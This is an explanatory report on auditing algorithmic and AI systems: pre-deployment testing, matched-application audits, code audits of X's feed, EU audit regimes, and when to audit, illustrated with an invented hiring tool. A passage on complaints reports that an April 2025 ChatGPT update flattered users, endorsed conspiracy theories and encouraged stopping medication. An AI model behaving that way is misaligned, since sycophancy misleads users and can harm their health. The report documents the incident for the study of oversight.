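A silent trial cannot show how people will respond to the tool's scores, because nobody sees the scores during the trial. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* therefore treats the workflow as a separate question, ideally answered by a randomised comparison of outcomes with and without the tool. Measuring how often staff agree with the tool is not enough, since frequent agreement may mean that they rely on it sensibly or that they have stopped checking it.

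The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to undergo a conformity assessment before they go on the market. In some cases an outside body carries it out. These assessments rely heavily on documentation. *Can AI be Auditable?* says many developers regard documentation as optional and too slow for their industry.

### Test data that leaves people out

Held-out data shows how well a tool would have worked for people like those in the records, but the people it will score may be different. The records may also lack outcomes for people whom earlier decision-makers turned away, a problem known as selective labels. The supermarket knows which of its employees stayed a year, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have stayed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant before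 trial, nobody can learn whether that person would have failed to appear, which is what the court's risk tool is supposed to predict.

An invented example shows how far this can distort a result. The supermarket has records of 1,000 past applicants and plans to use the tool in new stores, where more applicants have career gaps.

| | No career gap | Career gap |
|---|---|---|
| Past applicants | 900 | 100 |
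| Hired, so the outcome is known | 450 | 10 |
| Tool's prediction was wrong | 45 | 4 |
| Share of applicants at the new stores | 70% | 30% |

The tool was wrong about 49 of the 460 people hired, or 11 per cent. Its error rate was 10 per cent for people without a career gap and 40 per cent for people with one. At the new stores, where 30 per cent of people have a career gap, the expected error rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%.

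Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, give a general method for correcting both problems at once. Its starting point is to multiply each observed error by a weight:

*w*(*x*) = [*p*ₜ(*x*) / *p*ₛ(*x*)] × [1 / *π*(*x*)]

Here *p*ₜ(*x*) is how common people of type *x* are where the tool will be used, *p*ₛ(*x*) is how common they are in the old records, and *π*(*x*) is the share of type *x* people in the old records whose outcome is known. For applicants with career gaps, the weight is (0.3 / 0.1) × (1 / 0.1) = 30. Adding up the weighted errors and dividing by 1,000 gives the same 19 per cent. But one more mistake among those ten employees would raise the estimate by three percentage points, so the supermarket should not trust the estimate much.

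Ulichney and Coston reduce such instability by adding a second model that predicts the tool's errors. They tested the method on US intensive care records, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the correct answers. It was the least biased of four methods at the three hospitals whose patients differed from those in the training data. Methods that corrected only one of the two problems could be badly wrong.

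All such corrections assume that the people selected resemble rejected people with the same recorded characteristics. If recruiters hired the ten applicants with career gaps because they interviewed unusually well, and nobody recorded the interviews, the correction fails. The auditor cannot test this assumption from the data. In Ulichney and Coston's simulations, every method became more biased as unrecorded factors played a larger part in selection. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops methods for cases where unrecorded factors affect selection. The supermarket could also collect some of the missing outcomes by hiring a few borderline applicants at random.

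Past decisions can also shape the outcome a model is trained to predict. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery for it, so a model trained on that definition learns about when surgeons choose to operate as well as about kidneys.

### Parts that pass and systems that fail

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* attributes the crashes largely to failures in how the parts of the system worked together. An update to the control software went out without adequate review, and pilots had no training in countering the errors it caused. Aerospace auditors test the whole system to find faults of this kind.

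AI auditors seldom examine the full system. The review cites a count in which 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3 per cent the full system. It also criticises an audit that was presented as an assessment of systems for classifying skin cancer but measured only the models. Testing the hiring tool's scoring model only on neatly typed data would be the same mistake. In use, the software that reads CVs might skip the second column of a two-column layout, so even an accurate model would score applicants on incomplete information.

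Results for one combination of model and supporting software may not hold for another. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same supporting software raised one model to the top of the scale on one measure and made no difference to another model.

Organisations often rely on a human reviewer to catch an AI system's errors. *READY or Not* (2026) recommends measuring how often reviewers succeed, and cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 100 qualified applicants and recruiters reinstate 20 of them, the audit should report 80 wrongful rejections rather than assume that recruiters will catch them all.

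As *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* points out, people and AI systems influence each other over time in ways that can amplify biases, and no test before release, even a good test of the whole system, can fully anticipate this.

### Meeting the standard without setting a pass mark

All five laboratory reports in the DNA software study by Jin and colleagues could pass as compliant, and the study also shows what can happen when nobody has to set pass marks in advance. The program, STRmix, calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if the suspect did not. Laboratories must validate the program before using it in real cases, and the standard, ASB 018, published in 2020, sets out what that validation should include.

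To judge compliance, the researchers extracted every instruction containing the word "shall" and read each one in the way most favourable to the laboratory. They then compared reports from four laboratories with the standard's aims and found that the reports fell short at every stage, from setting the audit's scope to communicating the results.

One gap in the testing was the role of the analysts who use the program. An analyst must estimate how many people contributed to a DNA sample and enter that number. Two laboratories entered the true number in their main accuracy tests, although analysts do not know it in real cases. Another laboratory used analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. Some reports claimed that trained analysts would notice the program's errors but included no test of this.

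The reports also seldom stated what result would count as a failure. Maryland's police laboratory found false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent and false negative rates of up to 16 per cent, and concluded that the program had performed "as expected". A New York report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". A defence lawyer might have wanted a stricter limit on errors, but no limit had been set that the lawyer could dispute.

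The standard's wording allows this because it defines validation as a check against "predetermined specifications" but never requires laboratories to write any. Its instructions are to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of wrong estimates, which a laboratory can do in a paragraph. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do each task, the minimum they must do, and which steps must come first, such as writing down which kinds of sample the laboratory intends to analyse.

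Only one report in the study claimed to follow ASB 018, and three were older than the standard, so the study shows what the standard permits but not what effect it had. The sample is also small for a program that 91 US laboratories use, and two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software. But the criticism of the standard's wording does not depend on the sample, because anyone can check that the standard requires no pass mark.

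### Making it possible to stop

An organisation that has promised a launch date has a reason to interpret a poor result generously. Raji and colleagues describe a proper audit as boring and slow, whereas AI development is usually fast. The audited company may even do the testing itself. In the DNA study, according to a memo in Colorado's report, the program's developer supplied the summary and data for the laboratory's validation.

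Few audits establish who can resist this pressure. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* found that only 6.9 per cent of the 58 documents it reviewed assessed oversight, which includes whether anyone has clear authority over deployment. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* would ask deployers how they decided a model was ready, how they would know when to withdraw it and how they documented the process. The supermarket could answer most of these questions on one page, as in the invented entries below.

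| Part of the record | Entry for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Who decides | The head of compliance, who has no bonus tied to the launch. Only the chief executive can overrule a stop, in writing and with reasons |
| What the decision covers | Version 3, cut-off of 70, shop-floor jobs, all stores |
| Pass marks, dated before testing | The tool wrongly rejects at most 15% of qualified applicants in any group; recruiters correct at least half of planted errors |
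| Results | 12% wrongly rejected overall, but 24% of those with career gaps; recruiters corrected 20% of planted errors |
| Decision | Stop. No store may use this version |
| What would reopen it | A new version that meets the same pass marks on new data |
| What remains unknown | How rejected applicants would have performed in the job |
| Documents kept | Test plan, data description, full results, objections from staff, signatures |

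Without the pass marks, the project team could point to the overall figure of 12 per cent and call the tool a success. The supermarket may decide that 15 per cent was too strict, but it should then explain the change and test again on new data, so that it isn't choosing a pass mark to fit the result.

The decision-maker also needs an option between full release and cancellation, such as the limits on use that the DNA standard was meant to produce. The supermarket could use the tool only for jobs for which it passed. If no safe use remains, cancellation is a legitimate result of the audit, as when Amsterdam abandoned a welfare-fraud model after a pilot.

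The developer and the deployer each need their own record, because the developer decides whether the tool is fit to sell, while the supermarket, as deployer, decides whether it is fit for use with its own applicants, cut-off score and recruiters. Banks already validate the models they buy as well as those they build. A favourable audit from the developer can save the supermarket some work on the model, but it cannot show whether the supermarket's recruiters will notice a wrong score.

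## Auditing a system in use

Once recruiters start using a hiring tool's scores to reject people, an auditor can study how the tool affects real applicants. The auditor might analyse records of past decisions, send in test applications, run automated accounts, read the code, collect complaints or investigate a single incident.

### Records of real decisions

An auditor analysing decision records needs one row per applicant, with the score, the version of the tool, the cut-off, the recruiter's decision and the applicant's group. The rows show how many people a disparity affected, and often where it arose. Suppose women get fewer interviews than men at the supermarket, where the rule is to interview everyone who scores above 70. If recruiters interview 90 per cent of the men above that score and 80 per cent of the women, part of the gap comes from the recruiters. Researchers used similar records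 to find racial bias in an algorithm that allocated extra health care in the US.

Records are weaker evidence of causes. For example, women may have applied more often for popular shifts, where stores interview a smaller share of applicants. A matched test removes such differences because the auditor invents the applicants.

### Matched applications

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces matched tests to US civic groups that worked with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s to document racial discrimination. Early tests used real people, but most researchers now send written applications, which are cheaper and easier to control. In the best-known study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four CVs each. CVs with white-sounding names got about 50 per cent more callbacks than similar ones with Black-sounding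 names.

The same method can test whether mentioning a year of parental leave lowers an applicant's chance of an interview at the supermarket. The first difficulty is varying only the leave, because an applicant who took a year off has either less experience or an earlier career start than one who did not. The auditor gives the applicant who took leave an earlier start, so that both have worked the same number of years.

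Two identical CVs would look suspicious, so the auditor writes two comparable ones and tosses a coin for each vacancy to decide which will mention the leave. A second toss decides which is sent first, and both arrive within a few days of each other. The auditor records whether each CV receives an invitation to interview within three weeks, and declines invitations at once so that real applicants do not lose their places.

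The number of pairs depends on two quantities. One is *d*, the difference in invitation rates that the auditor wants to be able to detect. The other is *D*, the share of pairs in which exactly one applicant gets an invitation. Pairs with the same result for both applicants reveal nothing about which one the employer prefers. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of pairs is roughly

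*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *D* / *d*² ≈ 7.84 × *D* / *d*².

| Difference to detect | *D* = 10% | *D* = 15% | *D* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 310 pairs | 470 pairs | 940 pairs |
| 3 percentage points | 870 pairs | 1,310 pairs | 2,610 pairs |
| 2 percentage points | 1,960 pairs | 2,940 pairs | 5,880 pairs |

Halving the difference in invitation rates quadruples the number of pairs needed. Pairing still requires far fewer applications than sending unmatched ones to separate vacancies. If the true invitation rates were 30 and 25 per cent, an auditor would need 940 applications in 470 pairs, compared with about 2,500 unmatched applications. The auditor does not know *D* beforehand but can estimate it from a small pilot. If many pairs go to the same few stores, the auditor will need more pairs, because one recruiter's habits would influence many results.

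Suppose the auditor sends one pair of applications to each of 470 vacancies. Both applicants are invited at 95 vacancies, neither at 305, only the applicant without leave at 48, and only the applicant with leave at 22. The invitation rate is 30.4 per cent without leave and 24.9 per cent with it, a difference of 5.5 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to 9. If leave made no difference, each of the 70 pairs in which only one applicant was invited would be equally likely to favour either applicant, and a split at least as uneven as 48 to 22 would occur in fewer than one in 200 such audits.

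The auditor can conclude that mentioning parental leave reduced the chance of an interview for applications like these, at these stores, in this period. The test does not show whether the tool or the recruiters caused the reduction. To find out, the auditor would need to run the same CVs through the tool alone and compare the scores. A small gap would not have cleared the supermarket. If the gap had been 1 point, the interval would have run from about −2.5 to 4.5, which includes a substantial penalty.

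A matched test also covers only one step of hiring. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 such studies of racial discrimination. Only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and those showed substantial further discrimination after the callback.

### Automated accounts that imitate users

Auditors can test social media platforms by creating accounts. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 audits, defines a "sock puppet" as a computer program that impersonates a user to test an algorithm. If the program's actions could affect real users, it is a "carrier puppet", which raises harder ethical questions. Auditors can also recruit real users. The Markup recruited a panel of volunteers who installed a browser that recorded what Facebook and YouTube showed them.

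*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) proposes using simulated users to check compliance with the EU's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. An auditor could create accounts that differ only in their stated age, have them watch the same videos about running shoes, and see whether the accounts with a stated age of 15 then get more shoe advertisements than accounts that did not watch the videos. This can show how the live system treats accounts of a certain kind, but not how many real teenagers have the same experience. Small choices, such as how long each session lasts, can also change the result.

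Accounts are useful for checking a platform's explanations of why it shows particular videos. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

Auditors who test a live product have to decide which settings to use. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition service, the service wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used a confidence threshold of 80 per cent, when Amazon recommended 99 per cent for public safety. The ACLU replied that 80 per cent was the default. Vecchione and colleagues favour testing a system as people actually use it, rather than as they ideally would. That seems right for a post-deployment audit, though the best evidence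 would be the settings that police forces choose.

### Reading the code: the audit of X

Tests from outside can show that a platform favours certain posts, but rarely why. Source code can help explain why, but few auditors get to see it. According to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), a review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that inspected source code. In November, they published a code audit of the system that selects posts for X's "For You" timeline. X had voluntarily released much of the code in 2023 and updated it in 2025.

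The release has about 615,000 lines, so the auditors worked backwards from what users see. They listed the components that X had described as live or new, started at the code that assembles the timeline, and traced each component's inputs upstream until the trail ended. They also checked that the released system actually calls each piece of code. Finally, they sorted the components into four classes:

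- the logic and its settings are both visible;
- the logic is visible, but X sets the values elsewhere;
- the code calls an outside service whose workings are hidden;
- only a name appears.

They found 13 places where running code depends on something missing from the release, several of which involve the system's central decisions. The system gathers about 1,700 posts for each timeline, and a model predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to or otherwise engage with each one. The post's basic score is a weighted sum of these predictions. The release omits the model and sets all 30 weights to a default of zero, which X can replace when the system runs. The code therefore shows that X ranks posts by predicted engagement, but not which kinds of engagement it rewards. Similarly, the code includes filters for posts that X's language model, Grok, labels as spam, but not the criteria Grok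 uses.

The findings on paid accounts show the method's value and limits. In 2023, the code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Those boosts no longer run, but the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status, and nobody outside X can tell how much that affects the ranking.

The auditors avoided false findings by checking which code was live. Leftover code from 2023 refers to 36 settings that the release no longer defines, including some for filtering out posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who only searched the text of the code could have reported those filters as still in use.

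The audit describes the released code, which may differ from what X runs. Bekavac and Mayer cannot say which optional parts X has switched on, and they did not analyse a rewritten version that X published in January 2026. Their list of what they could not determine is most useful to regulators and to researchers with legal rights to data, who can use it to decide what to request, such as the real weights and Grok's instructions.

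### Complaints and incidents

All these methods start with a question the auditor has thought of, but people affected by a system may notice problems that nobody thought to test for. In April 2025, users complained online that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them, endorse conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* to argue for permanent reporting systems. They note that social media mostly picks up widespread, entertaining problems and could easily miss a fault that affects a small group.

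Dai and colleagues model their proposal on the US system for reporting side effects of vaccines. Anyone affected can report an experience with a particular product, an administrator combines the reports over time, and a pattern triggers action. The administrator can be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. They know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Existing incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems, so they contain little information about how any one system behaves.

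Collected reports can reveal a problem but not how common it is, because many people who are harmed never report it. Fifty complaints from parents about the hiring tool might mean that it is seriously biased, or only that a well-organised parents' forum encouraged its members to complain. Rejected applicants may not know that software scored them, so the supermarket would have to tell them and explain how to report a problem. The auditor could then use the complaints to choose what to test with matched applications.

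An incident investigation reconstructs a single case. If the tool gave an experienced shop manager a score of 3, the investigator would need the supermarket to have kept the original CV, the text the software extracted from it, the model version, the cut-off and a record of what the recruiter saw. The investigator also needs the stored output, because Bekavac and Mayer point out that rerunning a language model on the same post may produce a different label. The investigation can establish the cause of one failure, such as a misread page layout, but not how often that failure occurs.

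### How these audits go wrong

The system may change during the study. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Facebook and political polarisation in 2020, during which the platform's algorithm changed without notice. In the supermarket test, each pair arrives within a few days, so most changes would affect both applicants equally, but the final figure could still be an average across two versions of the tool. An auditor with query access can detect a change by resubmitting a fixed set of applications every week and checking whether the scores move.

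Companies may also delay or refuse access. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of EU law, one of them concerning researchers' access to data. The data companies do provide may be wrong. Godinot and colleagues mention errors in company data that undermined published research. An auditor with a contract can use it to set delivery dates, but an uninvited auditor needs a method that works without the company's help.

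When decision records lack data on traits such as race or disability, the auditor can guess each person's group from a name or address, which introduces errors, or calculate the range of results consistent with the available data. Matched tests avoid this problem because the auditor assigns the trait.

Auditors have the most difficulty detecting when a company treats them differently from the public. Meta runs a searchable library of advertisements that regulators use to look for scams. According to a 2025 Reuters report cited by Godinot and colleagues, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used, ran the same searches itself and deleted the fraudulent advertisements it found. The regulators then saw fewer scams in the library, although Meta had not adopted systematic checks on advertisers.

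### Hiding the real test

A company can also cheat by changing very few answers. Suppose an auditor submits 400 applications to the hiring tool, 200 from each of two groups, and sets a maximum gap between their selection rates. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by half a percentage point. If the gap exceeds the limit by one percentage point, the company can pass by changing two answers.

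The auditor can plant some applications for which it already knows the tool's genuine answer. But if 20 of the 400 applications are planted and two answers are altered, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of the altered answers is for a planted application.

Godinot and colleagues designed an audit that makes this kind of cheating harder. The company must first answer a much larger set of cases and commit to its answers. The auditor then retrieves only the answers it needs, using an encrypted lookup that hides its selection from the company. Since the company does not know which answers the auditor will retrieve, it has to falsify many more of them to hide the same gap, and is more likely to alter one that the auditor can check. The audit requires little extra computing and no changes to the company's model.

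Mathematical proofs and experiments support the design, which needs a regulator that can make the company take part and planted cases that the company cannot recognise. An auditor without that power can best protect the audit by looking like an ordinary user. For example, the company has little reason to treat a matched application differently when it comes through the supermarket's public job page.

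### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, the companies that run these services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as illegal content and harm to minors, including risks from their recommendation algorithms. The EU designated ChatGPT as one of these search engines in 2026, and it has until the end of December to comply with the additional duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

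Article 37, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires the platform to pay for its audit. The platform also chooses the auditor, so these "independent" audits are contracted audits in the sense used here. The auditor may not accept a fee that depends on the result, sell the platform related services in the year before or after the audit, or audit it for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor all relevant data and access to its premises.

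The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. Within a month, the platform must write an implementation report that sets out what it will do. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures it has taken. The public can read the audit report and the implementation report, without the confidential parts.

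The first reports appeared in late 2024 and covered 19 services. All except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in KPMG's magazine *Compact*. KPMG itself audits some of these platforms. In the second round, 19 of the 21 services with published reports received a negative overall opinion. Platforms most often failed in their duty to tell people who report content promptly what the platform decided and how they can challenge it. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* found that 43 per cent of the 2024/2025 reports gave a negative opinion on this duty.

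Outside reviewers were mostly critical of the first round of audits. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that the auditor EY often copied the law's wording as its test criteria and added Facebook's own definitions of vague terms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) partly encourages this by requiring auditors to base their criteria on benchmarks that the platform supplies. Holznagel argues that auditors must still interpret the law for themselves, since otherwise they only check whether a company follows its own reading of it. One benefit is that some of these definitions are now public. Facebook, for example, counts a decision on a user's complaint as timely if it is made within 72 hours.

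The audits were weakest on algorithms. EY's report on YouTube gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and other large firms used similar wording. Solarova and colleagues compared the audits of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok and found that auditors checked the same duties with inconsistent methods. The methods came from financial auditing, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow. That is a poor assumption for a recommendation system that keeps changing. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the reports on 19 services and also found serious problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data. Auditors passed all eight platforms compared in the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* on the duty to let users label paid content, though they apparently interpreted that duty differently.

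Many auditors also declined to judge matters the Commission was investigating, saying it might hold evidence they had not seen, which left gaps where scrutiny was most needed. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes an exception, FTI Consulting's audit of X. FTI was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on its systemic risk duties, citing the investigation and legal uncertainty, and hired BDO for the second round. BDO withheld its opinion on the matters under investigation.

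X's change of auditors shows how little the DSA's independence rules protect an auditor who reports unfavorable findings. The Gujarat experiment found the same weakness in pollution audits. However, the DSA allows platforms to change auditors, and the switch alone does not prove that X wanted a more lenient one.

An auditor who keeps the job may still have little effect. Some reports from the third round came out in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that FTI had rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adult users' privacy. FTI rejected that argument, but only a regulator can penalise the company for continuing to refuse.

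## Deciding when to audit and when to repeat the audit

The timing of an audit affects which faults the auditor can find and how many people those faults harm beforehand. In a hiring tool, for example, some faults are visible in the design documents, while others arise only when different people start applying or the developer changes the model.

### Six faults and when they show

The table compares the two timings for the supermarket's tool. The entries are judgements about an invented case, since real repair costs depend on the contract, the software and the number of people affected.

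| Fault | Before use | In use | Repair before use | Repair in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly chosen prediction target | Easy to find in design documents | Hard to find, because the tool may predict the wrong thing accurately | Choose a new target and retrain | The same, plus reviewing past rejections |
| Skewed training data | Visible, but its effect may be hard to measure | Clearer as more people apply | Collect more records, which delays the launch | The same, plus reviewing past rejections |
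| Unsuitable cut-off score | Mostly visible from old scores | Visible in real pass rates | Change one setting | Change one setting and contact people wrongly excluded |
| Staff who over-trust the output | Partly visible in a workflow test | Visible in how often recruiters overrule the tool | Train staff or redesign the screen | The same, once habits have formed |
| Changing population | Only as a forecast | Visible if someone tracks who applies | Limit where stores may use the tool | Retrain, perhaps after a long wait for data |
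| Vendor update | Visible only in an audit of the new version | Visible if someone repeats old tests | Decline the update | Return to the old version, if it still exists |

A badly chosen target is the clearest case for an early audit. Suppose a supermarket wants to hire people who are good at the job, but its hiring tool predicts who will stay a year. An auditor who arrives after launch may find that most high scorers did stay a year, which makes the tool look successful. Before launch, the auditor can question the target without running any tests. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, an article on an OECD website, advises that it is "never too early" to audit a system, though it draws on material from Holistic AI, a company that sells audits.

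Waiting is of limited help when the data is skewed. More people with career gaps will apply once the tool is in use, but if it rejects most of them, the supermarket still won't learn how they would have performed.

A bad cut-off is the easiest fault to fix, because an auditor can use old scores to work out who would pass at 60, 70 or 80. But old scores do not show how many people will apply. If 2,000 applicants a month score above 70 and the stores can interview only 500, recruiters will choose among them by a rule that nobody has audited.

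Over-trust is harder to test in advance because recruiters know during a test that someone is watching, and they have not yet spent months seeing the tool get things right. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly argues for routine audits because a system that does not appear to discriminate in a laboratory may still discriminate in a particular workplace because of how people use it there.

A change in the population shows up in the applications straight away, but its effect on accuracy may not. Because the tool predicts who will stay a year, the supermarket has to wait a year to learn whether the predictions about the new applicants were right. The auditor should therefore track who is applying instead of waiting for errors to appear.

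After the developer updates the tool, the last audit describes a version that the supermarket no longer uses. If the developer gives notice and keeps the old version running, the supermarket can audit the new one first and decline it with little disruption. But if the developer runs the tool online and replaces it for every customer at once, the first audit of the new version will happen after deployment.

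### What a late audit costs

Suppose a tool screens 10,000 applicants a month, and a fault present from the start wrongly rejects 2 per cent of them, or 200 people. If nobody repairs it, the fault harms 4,800 people over 24 months. An audit before launch has a 60 per cent chance of finding the fault, compared with 90 per cent for an audit after launch, when the auditor can study real decisions.

The expected number of people harmed with one audit is

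*r* × [*T* − *a* × *d* × (*T* − *m*)],

where *r* is the number harmed each month, *T* is the number of months, *m* is the month of the audit, *d* is the chance of finding the fault and *a* is the chance that someone acts on the finding. An audit at month 3 whose findings always lead to an immediate repair gives 200 × [24 − 1 × 0.9 × 21] = 1,020. Adding a pre-deployment audit leaves only a 40 per cent chance that the fault survives until launch, so the expected number falls to 0.4 × 1,020 = 408.

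| Audits | Harmed if every finding leads to a repair | Harmed if half do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Before launch | 1,920 | 3,360 |
| Month 3 | 1,020 | 2,910 |
| Month 12 | 2,640 | 3,720 |
| Before launch and month 3 | 408 | 2,037 |

An audit at month 12 is much more likely to find the fault than the one before launch, but it does worse overall because 2,400 people have already been through a faulty process by then. An audit at month 8 does as well as the one before launch. If the supermarket can afford only one audit, it should choose the later one when that audit can take place well before month 8 or when the most likely faults arise only in use.

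The figure of 408 assumes that the two audits succeed or fail independently. They may not, especially if the same auditor uses the same method twice. If the second audit would have caught everything the first one caught, the expected number is 660.

When only half the findings lead to a repair, the two audits together leave 2,037 people harmed, more than the 1,920 harmed with a single pre-deployment audit whose findings the supermarket always acts on. The supermarket would therefore gain more from repairing everything the first auditor finds than from paying for a second audit.

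Even 2,037 may be optimistic, because it is based on each audit having an independent 50% chance of leading the company to act. Managers who ignored the first report may well ignore the second. If half of all companies act on every finding and the other half on none, the average with both audits is 2,604.

Slow repairs also add to the harm. If the developer needs three months to fix a fault found at month 3, the expected number rises from 1,020 to 1,560, unless the supermarket stops using the tool in the meantime.

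### When to repeat an audit

The example assumed a fault that was there from the start. To catch later ones, the supermarket can list in advance the events that make an audit result out of date. Five are practical to track:

1. A new version. Before accepting an update, the supermarket resubmits the 500 applications from the last audit. If no score changes by more than a point or two, a short check may be enough. If 25 applicants move across the cut-off, the auditor should find out who they are and repeat the full test.
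2. A new population. With the error rates in the earlier example, an increase in the share of applicants with career gaps from 10 to 30 per cent raises the overall error rate from 13 to 19 per cent, although nobody has touched the tool.
3. A new cut-off. Suppose 50 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women score above 70, but only 20 per cent of men and 14 per cent of women score above 80. Moving the cut-off from 70 to 80 would reduce women's pass rate from 90 per cent of men's to 70 per cent. The supermarket can calculate this from stored scores before it makes the change.
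4. A cluster of complaints. The threshold should be low. If the tool wrongly rejects 200 people a month and one in 100 complains, the supermarket will receive two complaints a month, so a threshold of ten would probably never lead to an audit. Even a few complaints about the same problem can justify a narrow test.
5. An expired interval. A fixed date catches faults that none of the other events revealed.

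The right interval depends on how many people a fault could harm before anyone notices it. If a fault is equally likely to begin at any time, it runs for an average of six months before the next yearly audit. A fault that harms 200 people a month would therefore harm an average of 1,200 before the audit. Quarterly audits would reduce that to 300 but cost about four times as much. At a small employer with 100 applicants a month, the same fault would harm about two people a month, or 12 before a yearly audit, so the cost of more frequent audits might be hard to justify.

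Most laws that require repeat audits require them every year. New York City does this for hiring tools, the EU's Digital Services Act does it for large platforms, and Illinois will do it for large frontier developers from 2028. A yearly deadline is easy to enforce, but a company that changes its system a month after an audit could use the unaudited version for eleven months and still meet the deadline.

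Different departments will learn of these events. The purchasing team may receive the update notice, human resources will hear the complaints, and neither may have read the audit report. The report should therefore state which events invalidate it, and the supermarket should name one person whom both departments must tell when one occurs.

### The EU AI Act: one assessment, then monitoring

The EU AI Act requires an assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market and monitoring afterwards, but it sets no fixed date for a second assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, developers assess their own systems without an outside body for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and some products that already need outside approval, such as certain medical devices. Article 43 does not bar the staff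 who built a hiring tool from assessing it, so the assessment may not meet even the loose independence standard for an internal audit.

A "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this partly as a change that the developer did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance. The Commission's *Recital 128* page lists changes to the operating system or software architecture as examples, and treats a system with a new intended purpose as a new system.

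Systems that continue to learn while in use are an exception. If the hiring tool retrains itself every month on new employees, the developer can describe and assess those changes in advance instead of repeating the assessment each time. A new assessment every month would be impractical, but the exception relies heavily on how well the developer predicted the changes.

Of the five events above, only a new version clearly fits the Act's trigger. A change in who applies does not alter the system. A new cut-off might count if the developer had not planned for it, but probably not if the instructions let customers choose their own. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

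Monitoring has to catch problems that audits miss. The European Commission's *Article 72* page says that developers must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still complies. As the deployer, the supermarket must also monitor the tool, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page. If the supermarket has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may present a risk as defined in the Act, it must inform the developer or distributor and the regulator, and suspend use. In the worked example, suspension would stop the monthly harm while the developer worked on a repair.

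None of this is fully in force for hiring tools yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the main high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. It also removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

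Systems already on the market by those dates are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. A developer that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell the same design for years without the assessment, even to new customers. This gives developers a reason to release early and to avoid redesigning a flawed product. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

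### Colorado: from yearly assessments to notices

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required regular reviews of high-risk systems, including a yearly impact assessment. The law's start date was moved from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, according to *Colorado's AI Landscape* by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The state then replaced the law before it took effect. The replacement drops both the yearly assessments and a general duty of care, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

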